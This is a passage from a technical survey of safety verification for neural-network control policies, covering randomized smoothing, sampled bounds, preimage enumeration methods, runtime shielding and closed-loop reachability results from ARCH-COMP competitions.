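Probabilistic methods can help when the bounds remain too loose. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published for classifiers in 2019, treats the network as a black box, so it works with any size or architecture. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the action that the network selects most often. The guarantee applies to this new majority-vote policy rather than the original one.

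The noise has to follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ for every input. If the network selects the winning action with a probability p above one half, the smoothed policy keeps that action at every point within a distance of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable stays with probability p. Suppose that σ is 0.05 and that 688 noisy copies of a state all lead to "brake". With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.99, and the smoothed policy brakes everywhere within a distance of 0.05 × 2.33, or about 0.116.

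The radius of 0.116 is a straight-line distance over all inputs together. To cover a box in which each input varies separately, the radius has to reach the box's corners, so each input can vary by only 0.116 divided by the square root of the number of inputs. That is 0.041 for eight inputs and 0.002 for 3,072.

The robot also has to take the vote at every decision, because the proof doesn't cover the original network. A small policy runs fast enough to be evaluated hundreds of times per step. But noise of the same size on every input may be unsuitable when one input is a distance and another is a yes/no signal. A controller that outputs a steering angle also has no discrete actions to count. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues criticise smoothing and PROVEN, an earlier method that bounds the probability of a violation for a given noise distribution, for restrictive noise assumptions or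 a focus on classification.

### PT-LiRPA: sampling the range of each unit

PT-LiRPA, which Marzari and colleagues propose in the paper with the example network, keeps linear relaxation but estimates the limits l and u by sampling. It runs the network on random inputs from X, records the smallest and largest value entering each unit, and uses these to draw the lines. In the example, the true upper limit of z3 is 22, while intervals give 28 and a uniform sample of 4,603 inputs typically gives about 21.7. With sampled limits for all the units and lower slopes of 0, the bound on the margin is about 5.9, compared with −2 for plain CROWN and a true minimum of 7.

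The estimated limit is slightly too low, so the upper line is invalid for some inputs. The final bound is still correct in this example because the relaxation is loose enough elsewhere to offset the error. This won't always happen, so the result has a confidence level.

On image classifiers, the paper reports radii, certified with at least 99% confidence, that are up to 3.31 times those of PROVEN, 2.26 times those of randomized smoothing, and 3.62 times those of worst-case methods such as α-CROWN. These are the largest gains, not averages, and the methods provide different guarantees. The radii are larger than α-CROWN's partly because a probabilistic guarantee is weaker than a proof. The tests also don't include reinforcement learning policies, although the survey, which has the same first author, recommends the method for them.

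The confidence covers less than it may seem to. The first part of the guarantee, which uses a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks, is that at most a chosen share of further inputs will push a unit beyond its estimated limit, with a chosen probability over the draw of the samples. For a share of 0.1% and a probability of 99%, estimating one limit takes 4,603 samples, by the same calculation as for test episodes.

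A network with 300 units has 600 limits. Covering all of them at once with 99% confidence takes about 11,000 samples, which is still quick. The bigger problem is that each limit may fail for a different 0.1% of X, so in the worst case 60% of X could lie outside at least one of them. If the margin is instead checked directly on 4,603 samples and all of them pass, it fails on at most 0.1% of X with the same confidence, and no relaxation is needed.

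Marzari and colleagues point out that Wilks's result doesn't limit how far a value may exceed its estimate. In PT-LiRPA, they therefore bound this error using extreme value theory, which infers how far a maximum may lie beyond the largest values in a sample. They claim that, with this addition, the output bound holds at the stated confidence for every input in X, not just a share of them.

This inference requires the sampled values to be informative about the extreme. If a unit's value rises sharply in a region that occupies a millionth of X, 11,000 samples have about a 1% chance of landing there, and the values elsewhere may not reveal it. A network can contain such a region, especially if someone built it in deliberately. The 99% is therefore confidence under the method's statistical assumptions, which is weaker than a 99% chance that an arbitrary network has no counterexample.

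### When a probability is good enough

Marzari and colleagues argue that a worst-case verdict can be too pessimistic, since a single bad input counts as much as a large unsafe region. This is a good argument when errors are random and a single one does little harm, for example because a bumper switch stops the robot. A probability is also enough for comparing candidate policies or deciding where to run an exact solver.

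A probabilistic bound is not enough when someone can choose the inputs. If the policy fails on 0.1% of the input region, an attacker will look for that 0.1%, so its small volume offers little protection. The same applies if the policy tends to steer towards states where it fails.

The sample needed per state also depends on how many states are checked. If a developer checks 10,000 states with 99% confidence each, about 100 of the guarantees could be wrong. To be 99% confident in all of them together, the developer needs 99.9999% confidence in each. For a failing share of 0.1%, this raises the sample from 4,603 to about 13,800 inputs per state, which is practical for a small policy, but the adjustment is easy to forget.

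Most policies in the survey's comparison are small enough for a complete tool, so developers don't have to make this choice. A developer can run CROWN on all the states, tune slopes and split units where it fails, and use sampled bounds only for states that are still "unknown" at the deadline. The report to whoever approves the policy should list those states separately from the proved ones.

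## Mapping where the policy fails: enumeration and preimage methods

A developer can't tell from a single counterexample whether the policy fails at one odd reading or across a tenth of X. Enumeration methods aim to find every input in X that the policy network maps into Y, a set called the preimage of Y. Developers can use this set to decide where to collect more training data and where a fallback controller should take over. Computing it exactly takes far too long for most policies, so most methods approximate it. What a developer can prove from the approximation depends on whether it is larger or smaller than the true set.

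### A complete map of the toy network

The toy network with c = 1.5 is small enough to map by hand. The policy fails wherever

ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≥ 1.5

Each combination of active and inactive units contributes at most one polygon:

| Active units | Failing inputs | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Both | x1 ≥ 0.75, with x2 between −x1 and x1 | 7/64 |
| First only | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, with x2 ≥ x1 | 1/64 |
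| Second only | x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5, with x2 ≤ −x1 | 1/64 |
| Neither | none | 0 |

The three polygons together cover 9/64 of the square, or 14.1%.

A fallback controller would be simpler if it only had to test whether x1 is at least 0.75. The box of states that pass this test lies entirely inside the failing set and covers 88.9% of it. It misses two small triangles near the corners, where x1 is between 0.5 and 0.75.

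The largest box that fits into one of these triangles covers half its area and leaves two smaller triangles. Three boxes therefore cover 94.4% of the failing set, seven cover 97.2%, and 15 cover 98.6%. Halving the uncovered share takes about twice as many boxes, and the number usually grows faster with more inputs. This helps explain why the experiments described below use coverage targets of 75% or 90%.

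### Why counting failures is harder than finding one

Finding a counterexample is NP-hard, and measuring the whole failing set is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"). #P is the class of problems that count a puzzle's solutions, where a computer can check each solution quickly. An efficient algorithm for a #P-hard problem would make it possible to count the solutions of every such puzzle efficiently. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, because the count shows whether there are any. It can also be much harder. If every clause of a logic puzzle has only two parts, a computer can quickly decide whether a solution exists, but counting the solutions is still #P-hard.

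The 3SAT network from the first section shows the connection. Its counterexamples are exactly the solutions of the puzzle, but they are isolated points without any volume. Two extra ReLU units per input can fix this by rounding:

5·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6)

This gives 0 for every x up to 0.4 and 1 for every x from 0.6 up, and the units that rule out fractions exclude the values in between. In a puzzle with n variables, each solution now corresponds to a failing cube of volume 0.4^n. Anyone who could compute the failing volume exactly could divide it by 0.4^n to get the number of solutions.

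*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) points out that enumeration is #P-hard too, because a complete list of regions also gives the count. Unless P = NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can even estimate the count within a constant factor. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when there are no solutions, so it would solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a solution exists.

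A rough estimate of the failing share is still easy to get. With 10,000 random samples from the square, the estimate for the toy network falls within about 0.7 percentage points of 14.1% in 95% of cases. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because an estimate with that much error can't distinguish a share of zero from one in a billion. Sampling also doesn't give the boundaries of the failing regions. An exact count took Marzari and colleagues more than three hours, even for networks with only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units.

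### Outer bounds and inner bounds

The exact method that Kyle Matoba and François Fleuret published in 2020 divides X into the pieces on which the network is linear and keeps the part of each piece that the network maps into Y. The table for the toy network shows the same process on a small scale. Because there can be so many pieces, the method took an average of over 100 minutes on a set of small aircraft networks.

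Linear relaxation is much faster and gives an outer bound, a set that contains every failing input and usually some safe ones. In the previous section, the lower bound on the toy margin was c − 2 − x1. With c = 1.5, this is positive whenever x1 is below −0.5, so all failures lie in the remaining 75% of the square.

INVPROP (Kotha et al., 2023) tightens such bounds by working backward from Y, using the condition that the output is unsafe to narrow the range of every unit. In the toy network, a failing input has x1 at least −0.5, so neither unit can receive less than −1.5, whereas the previous limit was −2. The narrower range lowers the upper line over each ReLU, and a second pass then shows that x1 must be at least −0.19. Further passes push this limit towards 1/3, where the outer bound covers a third of the square.

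An inner bound contains only failing inputs but may miss some. To compute one, PREMAP uses the lower line α·z for each ReLU, which gives an upper bound on the margin:

m ≤ 1.5 − α1·(x1 + x2) − α2·(x1 − x2)

The policy certainly fails wherever this upper bound is zero or less. How much of the failing set this captures depends on the slopes:

| α1 | α2 | Inputs proved to fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
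| 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | 22.2% |
| 1 | 1 | x1 ≥ 0.75 | 88.9% |

α-CROWN tunes its slopes to raise the worst-case margin. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *PREMAP*, their method instead tunes them to capture as much volume as possible. It then splits X, either along an input or by the state of a unit, and repeats the calculation on each part. The user can stop it at any time and keep the regions found so far. In the toy network, splitting on both units produces all three polygons exactly. PREMAP takes random samples to decide where to split next, but its regions are proved and don't depend on the samples. It can also compute outer bounds.

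An inner bound of the failing set does not prove that the rest of X is safe. The policy fails everywhere in the box with x1 at least 0.75, but it also fails outside the box at (0.6, 0.95), where the margin is −0.05. A fallback controller that takes over only inside the box would leave the policy in control at that point. The outer bound proves that the policy is safe wherever x1 is below 1/3. Together, the two bounds show that the failing share lies between 12.5% and 33.3%.

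The roles are reversed for a map of the *safe* set, where an inner bound contains only safe inputs, so users need to check which set a tool returns. Marzari and colleagues make this harder because they write the output condition as the negation of the desired behaviour but call the inputs that satisfy it safe.

### Boxes from samples

ε-ProVe, the method in the same paper, avoids relaxation and uses samples. It draws a few thousand inputs from a box and runs the network on all of them. If every sample is safe, it labels the box safe, and if every sample violates the property, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size. The choice of cut has a large effect on the size of the map. For one two-input network, cutting where safe and unsafe samples separate best produced 355 safe boxes. Cutting along a randomly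 chosen input produced 2,319, for almost the same safe volume.

RF-ProVe is a later method from largely the same group, described by Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. It works in three steps:

1. It draws 20,000 inputs from X, labels each one by running the network, and trains many decision trees on random selections of them. Each tree divides X into boxes with a few comparisons, such as "x1 is at least 0.75".
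2. It keeps the boxes in which every training point leads to Y.
3. It draws fresh samples from these boxes and discards any box in which a sample does not lead to Y.

The boxes from a single tree have to fit together without overlapping, whereas RF-ProVe can choose good boxes from many trees and let them overlap, so it usually needs far fewer. On LunarLander, the fresh samples reduced the share of the mapped volume that was wrong from 3.54% to 0.3%, and the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

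The methods err in different directions:

| Method | Regions returned | Possible error | Proves the rest of X safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | Polytopes | None | Yes |
| INVPROP | Outer bound | Includes safe inputs | Yes |
| PREMAP, inner mode | Polytopes | Misses failing inputs | No |
| ε-ProVe | Boxes labelled safe or unsafe | A small share of each box may have the wrong label | No |
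| RF-ProVe | Boxes | Misses failing inputs and includes a few safe ones | No |

### How many samples a box needs

The sample size follows from the same calculation as for test episodes. If less than a share R of a box leads to Y, n random points from it all do so with a probability below R^n. Keeping this chance below δ requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

Marzari and colleagues choose δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, which gives −6.908 / −0.0050125, or 1,379 samples per box after rounding up.

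The formula applies to one box, but the paper's definition of the problem requires 99.9% confidence in the whole map. According to the paper, up to 1,024 boxes need fewer than 1.5 million samples in total. This is consistent with using the single-box figure of 1,379 samples for each box, which gives about 1.41 million. But if all 1,024 candidates were slightly below the required purity, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64% (1 − 0.999^1024).

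For 99.9% confidence in all of them at once, δ has to be divided by 1,024, which raises the number of samples to 2,761 per box, or about 2.83 million in total. That is roughly double, but still quick for a small policy. The divisor has to be the number of candidates tested, not the number of boxes returned, because every test is another chance for a bad box to pass. ε-ProVe already makes a similar correction. It uses 3,500 samples per box, and by its paper's calculation 3,250 are enough for up to 10,000 regions.

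RF-ProVe also uses a shortcut that weakens the guarantee. If a box already contains 1,379 training points and all of them lead to Y, the algorithm accepts it without drawing fresh samples. But the tree used those same points to set the box's edges, so they are not an independent test. Drawing fresh samples for every box would solve this with little extra computation.

The coverage guarantee has a bigger gap, because the theorem requires enough training data for even the smallest box to contain about 1,379 points. With trees of depth 5, the smallest box spans 1/32 of each input's range. A policy with four inputs therefore has about a million such boxes and would need more than 1.4 billion training points, but the experiments used 20,000. The coverage figures come instead from a separate test on 10,000 random inputs, which gives a reasonable estimate but not a guarantee. PREMAP's coverage is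 the same kind of estimate, although its regions are proved.

### Results on three control tasks

Marzari and colleagues compared the approximate methods on CartPole, LunarLander and DubinsRejoin. They aimed for 75% coverage on the first two tasks and 90% on the third, and stopped once a method reached the target:

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 66 | 32 s |
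| | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 72 | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 22 | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 97 | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 440 | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 42 | 59 s |
| DubinsRejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 s |

On the first two tasks, the differences in coverage mean little because every method stopped just above the target. RF-ProVe consistently needed the fewest regions. ε-ProVe was faster on CartPole and LunarLander, although the paper describes RF-ProVe as taking less time than the existing methods on all tasks. RF-ProVe has a clear advantage on DubinsRejoin, where it was the only method to reach 90% coverage. PREMAP covered less and took ten times as long, and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems.

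PREMAP's 0% error is proven, while RF-ProVe's 0.3% is measured and backed by a probabilistic guarantee. Whether ten times the speed justifies this difference depends on the use. The region counts also aren't fully comparable, because the paper describes all the regions as boxes, but Zhang and colleagues define PREMAP's regions as polytopes, which can have sloping sides.

These maps show where a policy prefers a particular action, not where it is unsafe. The CartPole property is that the policy prefers pushing the cart left while the pole's angular velocity is zero or negative. If the pole is tipping to the left, pushing left is usually the right response, so much of this map probably shows correct behaviour. The LunarLander property is that the policy prefers one particular engine, and the DubinsRejoin property is that it prefers one particular pair of commands. In their survey, Marzari and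 colleagues reprint the results as coverage of the "unsafe preimage", which could lead readers to think the methods had mapped failures.

A preferred action often covers a large part of X, but failures may be rare. If a policy fails on 0.01% of X, the 20,000 training points would contain about two failures, which gives RF-ProVe almost nothing to build boxes from. About 70% of the time, ε-ProVe's first 3,500 samples would all miss the failures, and it would then label all of X safe. For rare failures, an outer bound or a complete solver is a better choice.

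The 2023 paper includes a more relevant test, on three navigation policies with 22 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and five actions. The property tested forbids an unsafe action in a dangerous situation, such as when an obstacle is in front of the robot. For one policy, ε-ProVe found in 61 seconds that 64.7% of X was safe, compared with an estimate of 67.6% from a million random samples. For another, the figures were 53.0% and 55.9%. It labelled the whole of X safe for the third, and the verifier VeriNet confirmed this. The method therefore found at least about 95% of the safe volume for each policy, but failures covered about a third of X for the first policy and almost half for the second.

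### Volume is not risk

Enumeration tools report volume, which weights every part of X equally, but a policy visits some states more often than others. Suppose a lander has eight inputs and each stays in the middle half of its range for most of the flight. The region where all eight do so makes up 0.5^8, or about 0.4%, of the volume, yet the lander may spend most of its time there. A failing region that covers 0.5% of X could therefore be almost irrelevant or affect nearly every flight.

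The survey suggests judging the remaining risk by the "size or probability mass" of the unsafe regions. These can give opposite rankings, and only probability mass relates to how often failures happen. To estimate it, a developer can run the policy from realistic starting states, record the states it visits, and count how many fall into each region:

risk weight of a region = visited states in the region / all visited states

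Suppose a robot running the toy policy tends to keep obstacles on one side, and a log of 2,000 states includes 4 in the large polygon and 60 in the small one where only the first unit is active. The weights are then 0.2% and 3%. The small polygon has a seventh of the area but 15 times the visits, so it should be the first target for retraining.

Counting states can still understate a region's risk if a failure ends the episode. With episodes of about 500 steps, a region that causes a crash in one in 20 episodes may account for only one step in 10,000. A better measure is the number of episodes that enter each region, multiplied by the harm a failure there would do. Counting episodes also makes the statistics easier, since consecutive states are strongly correlated but separate episodes can be independent. If none of 1,000 independent episodes enters a region, the chance of entering it is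 below 0.3% per episode with 95% confidence.

These weights apply only to the policy and environment that produced the log. A retrained policy takes different routes, and a robot moved to another building meets different obstacles. The volume of a region doesn't depend on the environment, so both numbers are worth keeping.

### Using a map for retraining and shielding

For retraining, missing a failing region is worse than including a few safe inputs, because the safe inputs only waste samples while the missed region leaves errors uncorrected. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro et al., October 2026) applied this idea to a network that marks safe states, not to a policy. It used a method based on RF-ProVe to find boxes where the network violated its safety conditions, sampled points from those boxes, and checked each point before training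 on it. Compared with training on counterexamples from gradient attacks, this reduced certification time and produced larger certified regions on all the benchmarks. A formal verifier still had to provide the final proof.

Running a runtime shield at every step can be slow. A map of where the policy fails can show where to switch the shield off, provided that the map never labels a failing input as safe. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested this on Particle World, where an agent moves around obstacles in two dimensions. They selected the five best of more than 250 trained policies. None collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

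The researchers first used ε-ProVe to divide the inputs into boxes, which took four to eight minutes per policy. Marabou then checked every box that ε-ProVe had labelled safe and moved any box with a counterexample to the unsafe set. This check turned the statistical map into a proved one and took another 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a large computing cluster. The unsafe set contained about 60,000 boxes on average, too many to search at every step, so the researchers merged neighbouring boxes. Merging adds some safe inputs to the unsafe set but never removes a failing one, so the result is an outer bound.

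With this map, the shield ran on 28.6% to 44.5% of decisions instead of all of them. Computing an episode took 31 to 40 times as long with the full shield as without one. The map reduced this to 13 to 22 times, cutting computation time by 41% to 65%. The full shield changed only 5% to 11% of the policies' actions, so the map still activated it about three to eight times as often as necessary. Corsi and colleagues also note that larger unsafe regions did not necessarily mean more interventions, since these depend on which states the policy visits.

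On a second task, robot navigation without a map, they skipped the Marabou step to save time. The shield ran on 1.3% to 61.7% of decisions, depending on the policy. In those experiments, a box where the shield was off could still contain failing inputs, so the guarantee was only probabilistic.

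## Guaranteeing safety over a limited horizon: closed-loop reachability and temporal logic

Closed-loop reachability analyzes the policy together with its environment, so unlike a map of failing inputs, it can show which of those inputs the policy might reach. Starting from a set of initial states, it computes, for each step up to the horizon, a set that contains every state the system could be in. The main difficulty is that small errors in each step can grow into very large ones.

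### One step, repeated

At each step, the tool first encloses every action that the policy can choose in any of the current set of states, using a reachability method for single decisions. It then applies the dynamics and encloses every possible next state. The next step starts from this new set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, calls the resulting sequence of sets a "forward reachable tube".

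The policy is safe up to the horizon if no set in the tube overlaps the unsafe states. If the policy must also reach a target region, the last set must lie entirely inside that region. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) combines both conditions into a reach-avoid property. As with single decisions, an overlap with the unsafe states only means "unknown", and showing a violation takes an actual trajectory that enters them.

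A system with one state variable x is enough to show how errors compound. Its policy is a network with two ReLU units:

```
x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)
u(t)   = 0.5·ReLU(-x(t)) - 0.5·ReLU(x(t))
```

The action u always equals −0.5·x, so every step halves x. If x starts in [−1, 1], its true range after five steps is ±0.03. Suppose a tool bounds the action separately from the state. It computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this range to the range of x, and gets ±1.5 for the next state. This bound allows the action 0.5 at x = 1, although the policy outputs 0.5 only at x = −1. The bound grows by half at every step and reaches ±7.6 after five steps, which is 243 times the true range.

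The tutorial by Everett measures the same effect on a double integrator, an object whose acceleration the policy controls, with a network of two layers of five units. The error is the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus one:

| Method | Network and dynamics | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separate | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | separate | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
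| Reach-LP | together | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-LP, 16 subsets | together | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 subsets | together | 670.26 s | 12 |

Reach-LP takes about as long as CL-CROWN, but its error is about 400 times smaller. With the initial set split into 16 subsets, Reach-LP is both tighter and much faster than unsplit Reach-SDP, which uses a more demanding kind of optimisation. Its error is still 34, which means that the enclosure is about six times as wide as the true reachable set in each direction.

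### Keeping the action tied to the state

Reach-LP is the method of Everett and colleagues. It uses CROWN to bound the action by two linear functions of the state instead of two numbers. For the two-unit network on [−1, 1], with a slope of 0.5 for the lower lines, the bounds are:

−0.5·x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5·x + 0.25

Adding x shows that the next state lies between 0.5·x − 0.25 and 0.5·x + 0.25, and so within ±0.75. Repeating the step gives:

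| Step | Separate intervals | Linear bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±1.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | ±2.25 | ±0.56 | ±0.25 |
| 3 | ±3.38 | ±0.42 | ±0.13 |
| 4 | ±5.06 | ±0.32 | ±0.06 |
| 5 | ±7.59 | ±0.24 | ±0.03 |

The choice of slope matters even more over many steps than for a single decision. With a slope of 1, the linear bounds match the true range at every step, while with a slope of 0 they stay at ±1 forever.

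Linear bounds keep the action tied to the state within one step, but a method that stores only a box between steps still loses the relationships between state variables. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45° at every step, much as a swinging weight's position and velocity do when plotted against each other. The box around the turned square is √2 times as wide, and the next step starts from that larger box. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. A zonotope avoids this growth because it can turn with the set.

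Taylor models keep these relationships by writing every later state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval for the remaining error. In the example, the first step gives x(1) = 0.5·x(0) + e, with e between −0.25 and 0.25. Higher powers of x(0) can approximate curved dynamics, but propagating them through a network takes a lot of computation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) therefore uses Taylor models for the dynamics and CROWN for the network. It forces CROWN's upper and lower lines to have the same slope, as in the example, so that the result is again a Taylor model.

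Polynomial zonotopes, another option, add products and powers of the factors to an ordinary zonotope, so the set can be curved. Both approaches are a response to problems with the first closed-loop tools, which passed a network's bounds, or a translated version of the network, to existing reachability software. According to Manganaris and colleagues, those tools often had large over-approximation errors.

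### What the user has to know

A closed-loop proof requires the user to specify the dynamics, bounds on the disturbances, the control period and the initial set. If any of these is wrong, the proof applies to a different system from the real one.

An omitted disturbance has the same effect as the wet road in the braking example. If a steady wind adds 0.1 per step to the scalar system, x can reach 0.225 after five steps, about seven times the proven bound of 0.03. A model that includes a disturbance of up to ±0.1 gives the correct bound of ±0.225. Everett and colleagues allow for such disturbances and for sensor noise if both have known limits. They also assume that the dynamics are known and are either linear or polynomial.

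The control period is easier to overlook, but it can change the verification result. Most digital controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold each action until the next reading. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a pendulum that has to stay within a range of angles between 0.5 and 1 second after the start. Using the same network and equations of motion, three tools modelled a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds and proved that the pendulum stays in range. A fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum misses the range. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had already reported different results for this benchmark and one other for the same reason.

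A related problem is that discrete-time methods enclose only the states at which the policy makes a decision. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and decides every 0.1 seconds travels 20 cm between decisions, so it could hit a thin pole even if no set in the tube touches the pole. Continuous-time tools also enclose the motion between decisions.

For users who have no equations for the dynamics, Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, train a second network to predict the next state and estimate its largest error from data held back during training. The analysis then assumes the worst error within those limits at every state. The guarantee therefore depends on the real errors staying within the estimated limits. If the data contain no icy roads, the error on ice may be larger than the analysis assumed. The method reports "unsafe" whenever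 the reachable tube overlaps an unsafe region, but "unknown" would be more accurate, because the overlap shows only that some error within the limits could cause a violation.

### Working backward from the unsafe states

When a policy fails this test, Gupta and Hwang also work backward from the unsafe states to find the initial states that could lead there, so the policy can still run from the others. Their method can represent sets with curved and dented boundaries, but such solvers usually divide the state space into a grid, which makes them practical only for a few state variables.

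Working backward can also succeed where forward analysis fails. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. A single convex set that contains both paths also covers the obstacle between them, so forward analysis returns "unknown" even if no path comes close to it. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) works backward from the obstacle and certifies a collision-avoidance example in which forward reachability fails. Splitting the initial set into the two groups of starting points may also solve the problem.

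The type of approximation has to match the purpose. To avoid obstacles, the backward set must contain every state that could lead to a collision. The earlier backward method by Everett and colleagues instead computes states that are guaranteed to reach a target. This is useful for choosing starting points, but if the target is an obstacle, a state outside the set may still lead to a collision.

### Three benchmarks from ARCH-COMP 2026

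At ARCH-COMP 2026, four tools attempted 12 closed-loop benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with Taylor models. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the dynamics and zonotopes for the network. immrax uses intervals or polytopes together with CROWN. The organisers do not rank the tools.

Three of the benchmarks show the main types of claim:

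- **Cruise control (avoid).** A car travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind a faster car that suddenly brakes. For 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds.
- **TORA (remain).** A rotating arm steadies a cart attached to a spring. All four state variables start within ranges 0.1 wide and must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. The controller acts once per second.
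- **Unicycle (reach).** A simple model of a car starts somewhere in a square with sides of 0.05 and must reach a target region within 10 seconds, with nearly the right heading and speed. The controller acts every 0.2 seconds, and a tiny disturbance affects the acceleration.

Sasaki and colleagues report these times for successful proofs, where a dash means that a tool reported no result:

| Benchmark | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
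|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| TORA | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | – | 65.6 s |
| Unicycle | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |

The times are not fully comparable because the tools made different assumptions. immrax again assumed a controller that reacts continuously. On the unicycle, JuliaReach treated the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that changes during the run. Run times also depend on how the method is implemented. JuliaReach's time for TORA fell from 232 seconds in 2025 to 66 in 2026, after its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries.

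The initial sets are also very small. The one for the unicycle covers a square with sides of 0.05 and a 0.01-radian range of headings. Covering a square with sides of 1 and every heading would take about 250,000 such sets. At 8 seconds each, that is 23 days on one machine, for a single narrow range of speeds. So even when a proof takes seconds for one initial set, it may be impractical to cover all the states in which a policy will start.

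### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Sasaki and colleagues name reinforcement learning as the training method for only two of the 12 benchmarks. For the three above, they describe controllers based on model predictive control, a method that plans by optimisation.

One of the two is a navigation task, in which a robot has to avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. The benchmark has two controllers of the same size. Its designers trained one in the standard way and the other on whole sets of states, to make it less sensitive to small changes. The times to prove the claim were:

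| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| immrax | – | 33 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |

The change in training cut CORA's time by a factor of about 180. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 640 parts for the standard controller but only 25 for the other. A developer who can still retrain the policy may gain more from changing the training than from switching tools.

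The other is a docking task, in which a spacecraft must respect a speed limit that becomes stricter as it approaches its target. No tool proved that it does so from the full initial set, although simulations suggest that it does. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit, but two other causes probably contribute. CORA's enclosure grew far too large over the 40 decisions, which would be a problem with almost any speed limit. The initial set also leaves little margin, because the fastest start at the closest corner is already at 98% of the limit. When the range of initial speeds was halved, JuliaReach completed the proof in about 7 seconds.

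Trying a second tool can help a lot on closed-loop problems. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after the six uncertain ranges were reduced to a hundredth of their width. But on one of the double-pendulum controllers, CORA returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds.

When the fit is poor, the enclosure keeps widening while simulated trajectories stay close together, as CORA's did in the docking task. A user can check for this by dividing the enclosure's width by the simulations' spread at each step. In the scalar example with separate intervals, this ratio triples each time. If the ratio grows steadily from the first step, the method is losing the dependence between variables, and a richer type of set is the most promising remedy. If it stays near 1 and then jumps, the set has probably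 become too large for the network's bounds, and splitting the initial set is more likely to help.

### Are standard benchmarks missing?

Marzari and colleagues call the lack of standardized benchmarks for multi-step verification an open challenge. This is no longer accurate for continuous control with known equations, because ARCH-COMP's category for neural network controllers, now in its eighth edition, uses shared models, networks and hardware. A user with that kind of problem has better evidence for choosing a tool than the survey suggests.

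For most other policies, the criticism still holds. The competition's networks have at most five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons, and none has memory. None of the benchmarks includes sensor noise or random dynamics. CartPole, which also appears in the survey's comparison, remains unsolved in the competition. It involves 500 decisions in 10 seconds, and CORA verified it only for an initial set with 2.6% of the original volume.

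Nearly all the controllers also output continuous commands, whereas a deep Q-learning policy selects one of several actions. If a set of states straddles the boundary between two actions, the tool has to follow both. With three actions and 50 decisions, this could produce up to 3^50 branches. The tool can avoid this by enclosing all the resulting states in one set, but that set may be very loose because it also contains the states between them.

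The benchmarks have no common format for specifications either, and the organisers still distribute them as plain text. This makes it easier to introduce differences such as immrax's treatment of the control period, and harder to notice them.

### Goals that depend on order: temporal logic

A reachable tube is enough to check that a robot arrives at a target and never enters a forbidden zone. Other goals, such as "collect the parcel, then go to the door, and never enter the zone", depend on what has already happened. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses these goals with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

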